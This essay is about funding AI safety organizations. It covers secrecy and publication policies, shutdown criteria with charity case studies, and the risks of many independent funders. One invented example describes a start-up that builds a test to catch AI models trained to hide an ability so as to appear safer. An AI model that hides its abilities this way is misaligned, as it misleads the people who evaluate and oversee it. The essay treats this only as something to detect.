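When Catalyze Impact presented its plans for an incubator, a reader asked how it would keep new safety organizations from turning into leading AI laboratories, since all the existing ones seemed to have begun as attempts to found safety organizations. Another reader objected that Anthropic had openly planned to build leading models from the start, and that DeepMind had never been a safety organization.

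Catalyze answered with the same measures it planned against mission drift: founders who shared its values, protective charters, and help with vetting investors and board members. It did not mention publication. A charter could include a rule on releasing research, but someone with legal standing would have to enforce it.

Catalyze asked for more ideas, and one reader proposed that it keep an option to buy each organization for $1 billion. Founders would then gain nothing by making a company worth more than that. This directly addresses the incentive that worries people, but few investors would fund a company on such terms, and a company worth much less than $1 billion can still speed up AI. Such limits also last only until someone with the power to remove them decides to. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

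Jacques Thibodeau's company was the one in Catalyze Impact's first cohort that planned to keep some of its tools private, sharing them only with vetted researchers and organizations. In the cohort announcement, he cited both the dual-use risk and a wish "to preserve our moat", meaning the company's advantage over competitors. Both reasons supported restricting access at the time, but they would conflict if an AI developer offered a good price for it. The announcement did not explain who would decide which users passed the vetting.

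### What secrecy cost MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, announced in November 2018 that it would keep its results internal unless it saw a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, worried that some of MIRI's new ideas might help people build powerful AI. He also wanted researchers to be free to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to publish.

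Outsiders then had little to judge MIRI by. A longtime donor who wrote a well-known annual review of AI safety charities stopped giving to MIRI that December because it disclosed too little. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, still gave it $7.7 million in 2020. At the end of that year, MIRI reported that its main line of secret research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. It has since turned mostly to public advocacy. The research might have failed even if MIRI had published it, but outside critics would have had a chance to spot flaws early. People outside MIRI also can't tell whether the policy kept a useful idea from the AI companies.

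Conjecture, a London start-up, published a more detailed policy on hazardous information in July 2022. It sorted projects into secret, private and public, recorded who could know about the restricted ones, and threatened to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose. Its researchers still published useful work. That December they shared early results on sparse autoencoders, which separate the concepts that overlap inside a model and became a standard tool of interpretability. The policy created extra work, because someone had to classify each project and keep track of who knew about it. Critics complained in 2023 that Conjecture had revealed too little about its main research plan for others to assess it. Leaders at MIRI and Conjecture wrote their own rules and could change them, so a donor would have had no say in what they withheld.

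ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, planned to make such rules a condition of funding. Its Safeguarded AI program set aside £18 million for a new organization to do machine learning research. Bidders had to explain how they would govern the organization and keep its work secure, and ARIA meant to weigh these answers along with the science. This is the right time for a funder to set conditions, since a founder who needs £18 million to begin will accept far more of them than one who already has investors. But ARIA dropped the plan in late 2025, as general-purpose models from the big companies were rapidly improving at the kind of work it had planned, so the terms were never tested.

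### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use, and forecasts what may come next. It began in 2022 and got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Its first products were simulated workplaces for training and testing AI systems on office tasks.

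Many people in AI safety were furious, and one campaigner called Barnett a sellout and a traitor. Another critic accused him of taking money from people who wanted to slow AI down and using the results to speed it up. The critic later corrected part of this, accepting that the donors had given the money to improve understanding of AI progress.

Barnett denied misusing anyone's money. He wrote that he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI and used them to speed it up, and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and no plans to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He also argued that employees don't owe lasting loyalty to the views of their employer's past funders, because people change jobs and change their minds. He still considered himself an effective altruist, someone who tries to use evidence to do the most good, and attributed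 the dispute to uncertain factual questions about AI.

This is a good defense against the charge of betrayal. Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI for more than two years, and his accusers produced no evidence that he had taken anything from Epoch. Critics replied that he could interpret "meaningful" loosely, and that the founders' knowledge of AI trends had probably helped them see a business opportunity. One commenter thought people might owe a former funder some loyalty for a limited time, but doubted that Barnett had broken any such duty. Even a commenter who defended the founders accepted that they had gained skills and a reputation at Epoch.

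A publication condition can't restrict those skills or that reputation. Epoch existed to publish its findings, so a ban on publishing would have defeated the purpose of the grants. Even if every paper had stayed secret, the founders could have left with the same knowledge. Contracts that forbid people to join or start a competitor are mostly void in California, where much of the industry is based, and a nonprofit that insisted on them elsewhere would struggle to hire.

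Epoch's funders could have learned Barnett's views by reading what he wrote. But if they had refused to support anyone who favored faster progress, they would have lost the range of opinion that makes forecasts useful. One critic of Mechanize called its founding a betrayal of sorts because he feared it would make funders more reluctant to support forecasters who disagree with them.

Epoch once accepted a restriction from an AI company on what it could disclose. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems. The contract kept Epoch from revealing the partnership until around December 2024, so many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying.

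### Does one small group's silence matter?

Secrecy makes it harder for others to find mistakes. Guest and colleagues propose restricted sharing, but they concede that it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes findings harder to check and build on, and they conclude that it will often be the wrong choice. For example, people could argue about whether Goodfire's plan to use interpretability during training would ruin an independent test for deception, but only because the company had described the plan publicly.

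A second objection is that the big AI companies will soon discover the same things anyway. If so, a small group that withholds a finding prevents little harm and gives up little good, because the delay is short. But withholding also takes reviewers' time and loses criticism however short the delay, so the faster the companies move, the fewer findings are worth withholding. Suppose that publishing a finding does 3 units of harm and 1 unit of good for every month until the companies would have found it themselves. Withholding it then saves 2 units a month. If the fixed losses come to 5 units, withholding is worthwhile only when the companies would have needed more than two and a half months.

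With these numbers, most small discoveries should be published, and a funder should try to restrict only the unusual result that would give developers a long head start. Even then, the team can often publish its claim and evidence while withholding the code, so that critics can still examine the argument. This works less well for a simple training trick, which a competent engineer can rebuild from a one-paragraph description.

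### What rules on dangerous biology achieved

Governments have tried several of these tools on hazardous life-science research. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked for two papers to leave out key details of how to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials had no workable way to give those details only to the scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

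Funders have been slow to enforce grant conditions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH required it to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had not done so, which EcoHealth disputed. Government auditors found in 2023 that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late and that NIH had not followed up promptly. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding in January 2025, more than five years after that progress report was due. A separate audit in 2023 found that the health department had not defined clearly enough which experiments needed extra review.

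These rules had advantages that AI safety funders lack. Biologists can name the viruses they worry about and measure how well they grow, and the US government pays for so much research that a ban on funding can ruin an organization. An AI safety donor therefore needs a narrower clause that is easier to check. It could cover only a few kinds of result, such as a method that cuts the cost of training a model by more than 10%, or a tool that produces training tasks automatically.

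Before releasing such a result, the grantee would show it to a reviewer who understands dual-use work, the sort of adviser Kidd wanted Catalyze to find. The reviewer would have two weeks to reply and could ask the team to delay release by up to 90 days or withhold its code. This requirement should last for a year after the final research payment, because papers often come out late. The funder could also hold back a tenth of the grant until that year is over, which is easier than reclaiming money the grantee has already spent. On a $150,000 grant, the funder would hold back $15,000. That is enough for a busy research team to remember to ask before posting its code, but too little to stop a founder with investors waiting.

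## When should a project be shut down, and who decides?

The clearest way to handle a possible shutdown is to agree at the start on a result the organization must reach by a set date, and on who will decide whether it closes. Some charities have closed projects on good evidence while they still had money. But there appears to be no public example of an AI safety organization that closed because it missed a target it had set in advance.

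### What a usable criterion contains

A usable shutdown criterion has four parts. It sets a date for the decision, so that nobody has to raise the question, and describes a result that an outsider could check. It names one person to decide, because a group of friendly colleagues can put off a decision for years. It also includes a plan for the staff, remaining money, data and code, since closing is much easier when the staff know how they will cover their living expenses.

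Take an invented start-up whose two founders have a seed grant of $200,000 for 12 months. They want to build a test that reveals when an AI model is hiding an ability, which a model might do to appear safer than it is. The work costs $17,000 a month, including $12,000 for the founders' pay. After ten months $30,000 remains, which the funder keeps in reserve. The founders and the funder could agree on this text:

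> In month 9, an outside researcher will give the founders 40 models, having trained 20 of them to hide an ability. The founders' test must identify at least 16 of those 20 and wrongly flag no more than 2 of the others. By the same date, at least two outside organizations must have used the test on their own models. If the company meets both conditions, it may spend the reserve on its work. Otherwise, it will close at the end of month 10. Only the reviewer named below, whom the funder pays and who has no stake in the company, may grant an extension, and she will decide by that date. She may grant one extension of up to three months, must publish her reasons, and may not let the founders spend the reserve on it. On closure, the reserve will pay both founders for two months and cover legal fees and storage. During those two months, they will publish their data and code, except for anything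 the reviewer considers dangerous to release.

A weak test is less likely to pass by luck when it is tried on more models. A test that catches 90% of models with hidden abilities would find at least 16 out of 20 about 96% of the time, while one that catches only 60% would do so about 5% of the time. With just five such models and a pass mark of four, the weaker test would pass about a third of the time. The condition about outside users is there because a test can work well and still be of no use to anyone.

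A vaguer version might read: "We will review our progress after about a year and wind down if the approach no longer looks promising." Suppose that in month 9 the test finds 11 of the 20 models, and one AI company has asked to hear more. Under the original version, the start-up has failed both conditions. The table shows what the founders could do under the vaguer one.

| Part | Usable version | Vague version | How the founders can carry on |
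|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Test in month 9, decision by the end of month 10 | "After about a year" | Wait for the next generation of AI models, which might give better results |
| Result | 16 of 20 models found, two outside users | "Promising" | Point out that 11 of 20 is far better than guessing and that a company is interested |
| Decider | A named reviewer with no stake | "We" | Vote to continue, as the two people whose jobs are at risk |
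| Closing plan | $30,000 for pay, legal fees and storage | None | Apply for another grant before the review, because the money is running out |

Founders can argue in good faith for continuing their project, and they might be right. A workable shutdown process lets them make that case to someone whose job doesn't depend on the project.

However, the reviewer has no legal power to close a company. If the start-up's directors adopt the text as a formal resolution when they accept the grant, they at least have to reverse it openly to keep going. The funder can also refuse to release the reserve for anything except closure if the start-up misses its target. Neither measure would stop founders who had found investors in the meantime.

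### "We can always stop later"

People sometimes defend a doubtful project by saying they can end it if it goes badly. One essay applied this argument to AI safety research as a whole. Its author worried, much as Guest and colleagues do, that safety work might lead companies to release dangerous AI sooner. The author still favored continuing while the question was open, because stopping a research program is much easier than starting one.

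A reader replied that the opposite is often true, because something can be very hard to stop once people earn a living from it, especially if impartial outsiders lack the expertise to judge it. Both points have some merit, depending on what would close. If a whole field closed, its researchers would scatter and rebuilding it would take years. A single five-person organization is much easier to replace, so there is less reason to keep it open "just in case".

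Whether a project is worth starting depends partly on how quickly people would actually close it if it were failing. Suppose a project costs $200,000 a year. It has a 30% chance of producing $1 million more than it costs, and otherwise it produces nothing. If the founders always close a failing project after one year, the average gain is $160,000. If they take five years, the average loss is $400,000. The project is worth starting only if they would close it within a little over two years if it were failing. A donor who hears that a project can be stopped later should therefore ask who will stop it, and when. Even prompt closure won't prevent lasting harm if the project could cause it in the first few months.

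Charities face less pressure to stop than businesses do because, as Landes and Mawby argued, donors can keep one going even if it achieves little. In *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Eustis-Guthrie, who co-founded the charity, gave the example of the PlayPump, playground equipment that pumped water as children played on it. By the time reports on how well it worked began to circulate widely, its makers had installed hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand, and the US government had announced a $16 million contribution. Each PlayPump cost about four times as much as a hand pump and was harder to repair.

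An AI safety organization aims to protect the general public, who have no way of telling whether it has made them safer. They can't report its failure to funders the way a villager can complain to a visiting donor about a broken pump.

### The Maternal Health Initiative

Eustis-Guthrie's charity, the Maternal Health Initiative (MHI), came out of Charity Entrepreneurship's 2022 incubation program. It trained nurses and midwives in northern Ghana to talk to women about contraception in the months after they gave birth. She and her co-founder, Ben Williamson, began to have serious doubts that autumn. They decided that only running a real program could settle these doubts, and agreed to set them aside and revisit them in about a year.

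Eustis-Guthrie now recommends such "reevaluation points" to everyone. They guarantee that founders will reconsider their assumptions, and let them get on with the work until then. After she gave a talk about them, someone from a very large charity told her that the charity never used them.

MHI also had a target. It hoped to raise contraceptive use by about 10 percentage points, according to *Maternal Health Initiative is Shutting Down* (Williamson, 2024). Between September and December 2023, it tried two approaches in six hospitals. When staff gave contraceptive advice during babies' health visits, the share of mothers using modern contraception fell from 15% to 14%. When they gave it at check-ups soon after birth, the share rose only from 2% to 5%. In phone calls two weeks later, 22% of the women reached after the training said they were using contraception, compared with none of those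 reached before it. But the two groups included only 41 and 50 women, so the founders didn't trust the difference.

By MHI's own number, one approach had failed and the other might have passed. But the founders closed the charity mainly because they went back to the research and found little evidence that programs like theirs reduced pregnancies. They found only three studies that measured this. Two found no effect and the third found a decrease of 0.7%. Many of the women MHI reached were breastfeeding or abstaining from sex, so they were unlikely to become pregnant anyway. Williamson wrote that even a 10-point rise would probably not have made the program worth expanding.

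MHI had chosen a measurable target, but reaching it would have helped women much less than the founders had assumed. An outsider judging strictly by the target might have told them to continue with the second approach. The measurements were also hard to trust. At one clinic, survey answers suggested that staff were using MHI's materials in a session, but the founders were in the room and could see that they weren't.

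The founders took about two months to reach a final decision. The first disappointing results arrived around Thanksgiving 2023, they made a provisional decision before Christmas, and they confirmed it at the end of January 2024, about 18 months after starting. Winding down took another two or three months. Not long before, they had published a review of their first year with plans for 2024 and a case for funding them. Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning*, an opinion article about the decision, made clear that they still had money when they closed. They gave what was left to other organizations.

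Changing direction can be better than closing. New Incentives, a charity in Nigeria, started with cash payments meant to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After a couple of years it switched to paying families to vaccinate their children, and Eustis-Guthrie believes it now has more than 3,000 employees. MHI's founders had also considered a change of direction, but other groups were already doing the family planning work that MHI found promising, and neither founder wanted to lead a new version alone. A shutdown criterion could allow for such changes by treating a new direction as a new project that needs its own approval, so that founders can't avoid every deadline by changing the plan.

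### No Lean Season

Evidence Action is a large charity that tries to expand programs with good evidence behind them. In a report carried by the public radio station WJCT (2019), Karen Levy of Evidence Action said the charity would keep testing its programs as they grew and shut down those without impact. As reported, this promise set no deadline and no threshold for impact.

One of those programs was No Lean Season, which offered interest-free loans to poor families in rural Bangladesh so that a family member could travel for work in the hungry months before the harvest. Small trials had gone well, and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, made it one of its nine top charities at the end of 2017. That year, Evidence Action ran a large randomized trial of the expanded program and found that the loans did not lead more people to migrate. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean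 Season’s top charity status*, the two organizations began discussing preliminary results in July 2018. By late 2018 the program had lost its top rating and stopped asking for donations, but it kept operating while Evidence Action ran a second large trial.

Evidence Action then ended the program before the second trial's results were available. In February 2019, staff told Evidence Action's leaders that someone might have bribed officials for the program's government licenses, and that its local partner had asked for permission to pay another bribe. The partner refused to cooperate fully with an investigation, so Evidence Action cut ties with it. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, published in June 2019, explains that finding a new partner would have cost too much given the poor result of the first trial. The decision came about 11 months after the first discussion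 of that result and about four months after the bribery allegations.

The trial alone had only led Evidence Action to pause fundraising. That was reasonable, since one bad year might have resulted from how the program was run, but it also shows how a general promise to stop leaves room for one more test. GiveWell did not consider the program ineffective, but it agreed with the closure because it thought the money could do more elsewhere. Evidence Action's *exited programs* likewise describes weighing the cost of rebuilding the program against the charity's other opportunities.

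The closing plan worked for most of the money. Donors could choose where their share of the unspent funds went, and by January 2020 GiveWell's share had gone to a deworming program run by the same charity. But the local partner still held money meant for loans and had not agreed to return it. A closure plan should therefore cover funds and data that other organizations hold.

### Founding to Give

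AIM paused Founding to Give much earlier in the program's life. Founding to Give helped people start ordinary companies, provided they pledged to give effective charities half of whatever they earned from selling those companies. In two years it ran two cohorts, chose 38 founders from over 3,000 applications and launched 24 start-ups. In June 2026 AIM announced that it would not run another round for now.

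AIM had concluded that the best versions of the program, such as an incubator for health companies in India or a much larger program in San Francisco, would each need different skills and contacts from its own. It also wanted to concentrate on nonprofits. It did not report a missed target. Its evidence included estimates of the good that existing companies do and surveys of its founders. The median founder saw a 65–75% chance of starting something within three years without the program, so many of the start-ups would probably have existed anyway. The pledge seems to have mattered more, because founders said they would otherwise have given away about 10%.

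AIM did not say what criterion it used to close the program or how long it deliberated. One reader praised the program for having clear measures of success, which would show within two to five years whether it had worked. AIM agreed, and added that each cohort had only about £260,000 in direct costs, so one successful company could pay for a cohort. AIM therefore stopped before anyone could know whether the program had succeeded. Stopping makes sense if another organization could run the program better, and AIM published its lessons and offered to help whoever tried. The founders of a new incubator called Surplus said they were already using AIM's advice.

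Each of these three projects still had money or could probably have raised more. The people who closed them asked whether the same money and staff would do more good elsewhere, which is a much harder standard to meet than whether the project was doing any good. That standard was easier for Evidence Action and AIM to apply because both had other programs to run. MHI's founders had to give up their own jobs, and Eustis-Guthrie found looking for a new one worse than she had expected.

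### Do founders stop when someone tells them the truth?

Honest feedback could partly replace a formal shutdown criterion if founders often persist because nobody has told them plainly how they compare with others. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) tested this with 4,328 new ventures that entered 87 American start-up competitions. In 53 of the competitions, founders learned only whether they had won. In the other 34, the company that handled the scoring also sent each founder a private email with their rank. The competitions hadn't advertised this, so founders could not have chosen them for the extra feedback.

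Howell compared low-ranked losers with higher-ranked losers, both where founders knew their rank and where they didn't. Learning of a low rank made a venture about eight percentage points less likely to still be going with at least one employee besides the founder, a 13% increase in abandonment. Most of the effect came within six months.

The feedback probably did little damage, because the judges' rankings predicted which ventures would later raise money and grow, unlike the energy officials' rankings in Howell's other study. Howell also found no highly successful companies among the low-ranked ventures whose founders never learned their rank. Still, eight in a hundred is a small share, so while a frank email changes some founders' minds, it can't replace a decision by someone else.

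AI safety founders might respond less to feedback than the founders in this study did. Founders in the study responded less when they had fewer judges or when the judges disagreed, and each venture had 17 judges on average. An AI safety incubator may have only a handful of reviewers, who often disagree about what is useful. Founders also responded more before they had incorporated or raised outside money, so an incubator's feedback is likely to have more effect during the program than a year later. Women were more than twice as responsive as men. A program that relied on feedback alone might therefore lose some of its more self-critical founders while the most confident carried on.

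Accelerators, which give young companies a few months of intensive support, seem to have a similar effect. In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Yu (2020) compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that had not attended one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money before closing. Yu suggests that founders learned sooner how likely they were to succeed. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported this, which eases the worry that accelerators simply attract a different kind of company.

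A much larger study suggests that this depends on the accelerator. *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) examined about 750,000 American start-ups and 329 accelerators. The best programs improved companies' long-term results and were more likely to speed up the closure of weak ones. But most programs left companies worse off than if they had not joined an accelerator. NYU Stern's summary, *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*, puts the share at 60–80%. It also lists Endless Frontier Labs, which Hegde directs, among the best performers, so readers may want independent confirmation of the ranking. A high closure rate does not prove that an incubator is doing well, because bad programs can also cause closures by distracting founders.

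### Why AI safety organizations rarely close by choice

Founders in these studies could learn from sales and investors, and charities in global health can count deaths, pregnancies or migrants. An organization that tests AI models can count the models it has tested, but nobody can observe a catastrophe it prevented. Good research can also look like failure for years. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main line of secret research two years after announcing their secrecy policy, relying only on their own sense that it was no longer promising enough. If a funder had set a 12-month deadline, MIRI might have stopped sooner, but the same deadline might have ended a slower project that would have worked.

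Eustis-Guthrie acknowledged that assumptions are much harder to test in speculative work, and suggested that people at least write down exactly how speculative it is. A theory group could name a problem it expects to solve within 18 months and ask two researchers who doubt its approach to judge the solution. A training program could ask the employers of its graduates, a year later, whether they would have hired the same people without it. These measures are only proxies, and MHI's experience shows that people can reach a proxy without achieving the goal. The criterion should therefore include the assumption that links the two. For the invented start-up, that assumption might be that AI developers will delay releasing a model that fails the test. If the test works but developers ignore the results, the founders have as much reason to close as if the test didn't work.

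Without an agreed criterion for shutting down, an AI safety organization usually carries on until its money runs out, as Coordinal did when its follow-on grant fell through. Survival then depends more on fundraising than on merit. A persuasive founder can keep a weak organization going for years, and a strong organization can close because a fund happens to be short of cash, as nearly happened to Apart. Founders also spend their last months writing applications, and by the time they give up there may be no money left to pay staff or to put the code and data in order for others.

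MHI's founders closed their program because of facts that no outsider would have discovered, which suggests that founders should be free to close a project at any time. An outsider needs to decide only when the founders have missed their target and want to continue, because it is then hard to separate what they know from their hopes and their interest in keeping their salaries. Advisers might not take on that role unless someone explicitly gives it to them. Eustis-Guthrie did not fully trust her own advisers to tell her frankly if she was doing a bad job.

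Funders can also make it easier for founders to give up. Eustis-Guthrie expected people to think badly of her, and was surprised when they praised the decision and wanted to learn from it. Founders still need an income, though. In the invented start-up, the reserve gives both founders two months' pay on closure, a total of $24,000, or 12% of the grant. If they close at the end of month 10, they lose no income before the original end of the grant.

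## Does vetting still work with many funders and much more money?

A founder rejected by one funder can apply to another, so each refusal does less to stop a harmful project as the number of funders grows. Such a project needs only one funder who misjudges it. But with more funders, good projects that a single funder would have missed can also get funding. Funders could keep most of that benefit if they required a second opinion on risky projects and shared what they know with one another. They seldom do either, and the sums they handle are growing fast.

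### When a single yes is enough

Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide that a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the person with the most favorable opinion decides for everyone. This can go wrong even if nobody is selfish or biased, because when each person's estimate contains some random error, the highest estimate will tend to be too high, and more so in larger groups.

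If each funder has a chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N funders does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10%, that chance is 41% with five funders and 65% with ten.

By the same arithmetic, having more funders also helps good projects. If each of five funders rejects a good project half the time, all five reject it only about 3% of the time.

These figures assume that funders judge independently. If four of the five copy the fifth, the harmful project gets money 10% of the time and the good one 50% of the time, as if there were only one funder. If they copy only approvals, a harmful project needs to convince just one funder, so it still gets through 41% of the time, and it might collect five grants instead of one. If they copy only rejections, a good project has to convince all five, which happens 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point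 out that this is the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution.

| How five funders decide | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can fund it | 41% | 97% |
| Two must approve | 8% | 81% |
| Three must approve | 1% | 50% |
| All five must approve | Almost never | 3% |
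| Four copy the fifth | 10% | 50% |

Requiring two independent approvals beats relying on one central funder on both counts, but it loses some good projects that would go ahead if any funder could act alone. Take the earlier made-up batch of 100 proposals, 5 of them harmful. Requiring a second approval for every proposal would stop between one and two additional harmful projects and lose about 15 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful project does at least nine times as much damage as a good one does good. The panel in that example flagged about 18 proposals, 4 of them harmful. For those 18, a second approval would be worthwhile if the damage were only about 1.7 times the good. So funders should ask for a second approval only when a proposal raises a specific worry.

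Funders who can't consult one another can set a higher bar instead. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the average project is worth nothing, and funders' errors are as large as the real differences between projects. A lone funder should approve any project that looks better than average, but if there are four funders, each should approve only projects that look at least one standard deviation better than average. Careful bidders at an auction similarly offer less than their own estimate of an item's value, because winning means that everyone else thought it was worth less.

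*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 advice essay, argues that if other funders could have paid for a project, a donor's money makes a difference only when all of them have passed, and they may have known something the donor doesn't. The essay recommends asking them.

### How much money is coming

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expected about $1 billion of that year's AI grants to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and more to come from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises (Muehlhauser 2026, *AI safety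 is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

Few people decide where this money goes. In March 2026 a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated, with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If 50 people shared $1 billion a year, each would have $20 million to give away. That would leave about 100 working hours per grant if grants averaged $1 million, but about four if they averaged $42,000, as they did at the former Long-Term Future Fund. Grantmakers who are short of time therefore have a strong reason to favor large grants to established groups over the small grants that new organizations need.

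Far more money may follow. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading AI companies' success could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy for all causes. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a figure of around $40 billion in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public and donors would spend a tenth of their assets each year.

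Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so much of the staff's giving hasn't begun.

Only part of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but the fund is meant for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers whom AI displaces. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that much of the company's safety research will stay in-house. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that the new donors will pay out near the low end of forecasts, as earlier rich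 donors did. Still, if 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient planned for 2026.

Many of the new donors will be individuals, and Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees. If 100 of them gave independently, and each had a 1% chance of backing a particular harmful project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them backed it. Donors who give through an established funder avoid adding to this risk, but they also don't contribute an independent opinion. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and her husband.

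### What strict vetting costs

Careful checks take time, and some founders can't wait. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and started an organization with seed money from Coefficient. Both had other job offers, and Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, thinks the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient fails to fill a grantmaking job, the millions the new hire would have given away usually sit in an account for another year.

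Strict vetting also works against people funders don't already know, because checking them takes longer. One academic asked the Long-Term Future Fund to support what looked like promising research in a field that none of its grantmakers knew. One grantmaker had to ask around to find a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said the supposedly new idea was already common there. The check was worth making, but a busier funder might have rejected the proposal without reading it. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which covers a general grant competition with 654 applicants and 42 winners, reports that the organizers turned down some great ideas because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

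Coefficient recently closed a public call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying organizations the field lacks and recruiting people to found them. Muehlhauser says much of its success at this has come from finding founders outside its own networks. Even so, founders it hasn't found now have one less way to apply.

When one funder is much larger than the others, organizations also depend on what that funder finds credible. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of the field's funding through 2024. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient asks for more donors, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organizations.

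New donors from AI companies would ease that problem, but many of them would depend on the same share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. A crash could make ten apparently separate funders cut grants in the same month. Donors who own AI shares would also choose which critics of AI companies to support. Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

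### Did caution hold the field back?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd complains that grantmakers have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He accepts that this is sometimes right, but thinks it has taught founders not to expect support for ambitious plans. He also notes that incubators and training programs arrived later than the field needed them, and points to an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement because it might lower the field's quality. By his figures, the leading AI companies then doubled or tripled each year, while the number of working safety researchers grew by about 25% a year. Applications to his own program, MATS, were rising by about 80% a year.

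Others in the same discussion were less sure that growth was worthwhile. One commenter wrote that founders easily overestimate how much they achieve through other people, because recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier, useless one. Oliver Habryka added that safety organizations have no market to correct them. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants they now saw as harmful, including some for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach.

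Kidd's comparison with AI companies does show that the safety field was falling behind, but not that faster growth would have helped.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* supports Kidd's position with a calculation. Moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one ten times as good gains $9 million of value, while moving it from a project half as good as an ordinary one to an ordinary one gains $500,000. Grantmakers should therefore spend most of their time finding excellent projects rather than sorting mediocre ones. But if a $1 million project would do $10 million of harm, moving the money to an ordinary project gains $11 million, more than the gain from funding the excellent one. The case for speed therefore depends on how common harmful projects are.

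A reader connected with Manifund gave two invented examples of 100 projects each. In one, a single project produces 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. In the other, two projects produce 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Suppose screening stops half of the harmful projects but loses 30% of the excellent ones.

| Projects | Result without screening | Result with screening |
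|---|---|---|
| One excellent, four slightly harmful | +600 | +500 |
| Two excellent, three very harmful | −1,000 | −100 |

The reader suspected that the first example was closer to the truth, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. If that is right for most small organizations, broad screening wastes effort. But funders can screen some projects more closely than others. The essay on grantmaking advises funders who are short of time to accept some projects after little investigation, but not those that could do serious harm beyond wasting money.

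### More grantmakers, regrantors and referrals

Funders short of grantmakers can hire more. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to give away more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He says recent graduates have done well in the job, although Coefficient can hire only as many as its senior staff can manage.

Some readers doubted that the shortage was so severe. One was an occasional temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks people who know the field to investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. This reader named five well-known organizations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient needed more staff to fund them. Muehlhauser replied that organizations may want money from other sources, may have received a Coefficient grant recently, or may be waiting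 for a review, and that further grants to them might achieve less than Coefficient requires. He said most of his team's new capacity would go into planning and creating organizations, which takes far more time than answering applications. This explains why Coefficient wants more people, but it could probably move some of the waiting money sooner by doing lighter checks on groups it already knows well.

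Extra staff at Coefficient would give each proposal more attention, but they would not be independent like the funders in the five-funder example. They share notes and answer to the same managers, so a mistaken belief at the top could affect all their decisions.

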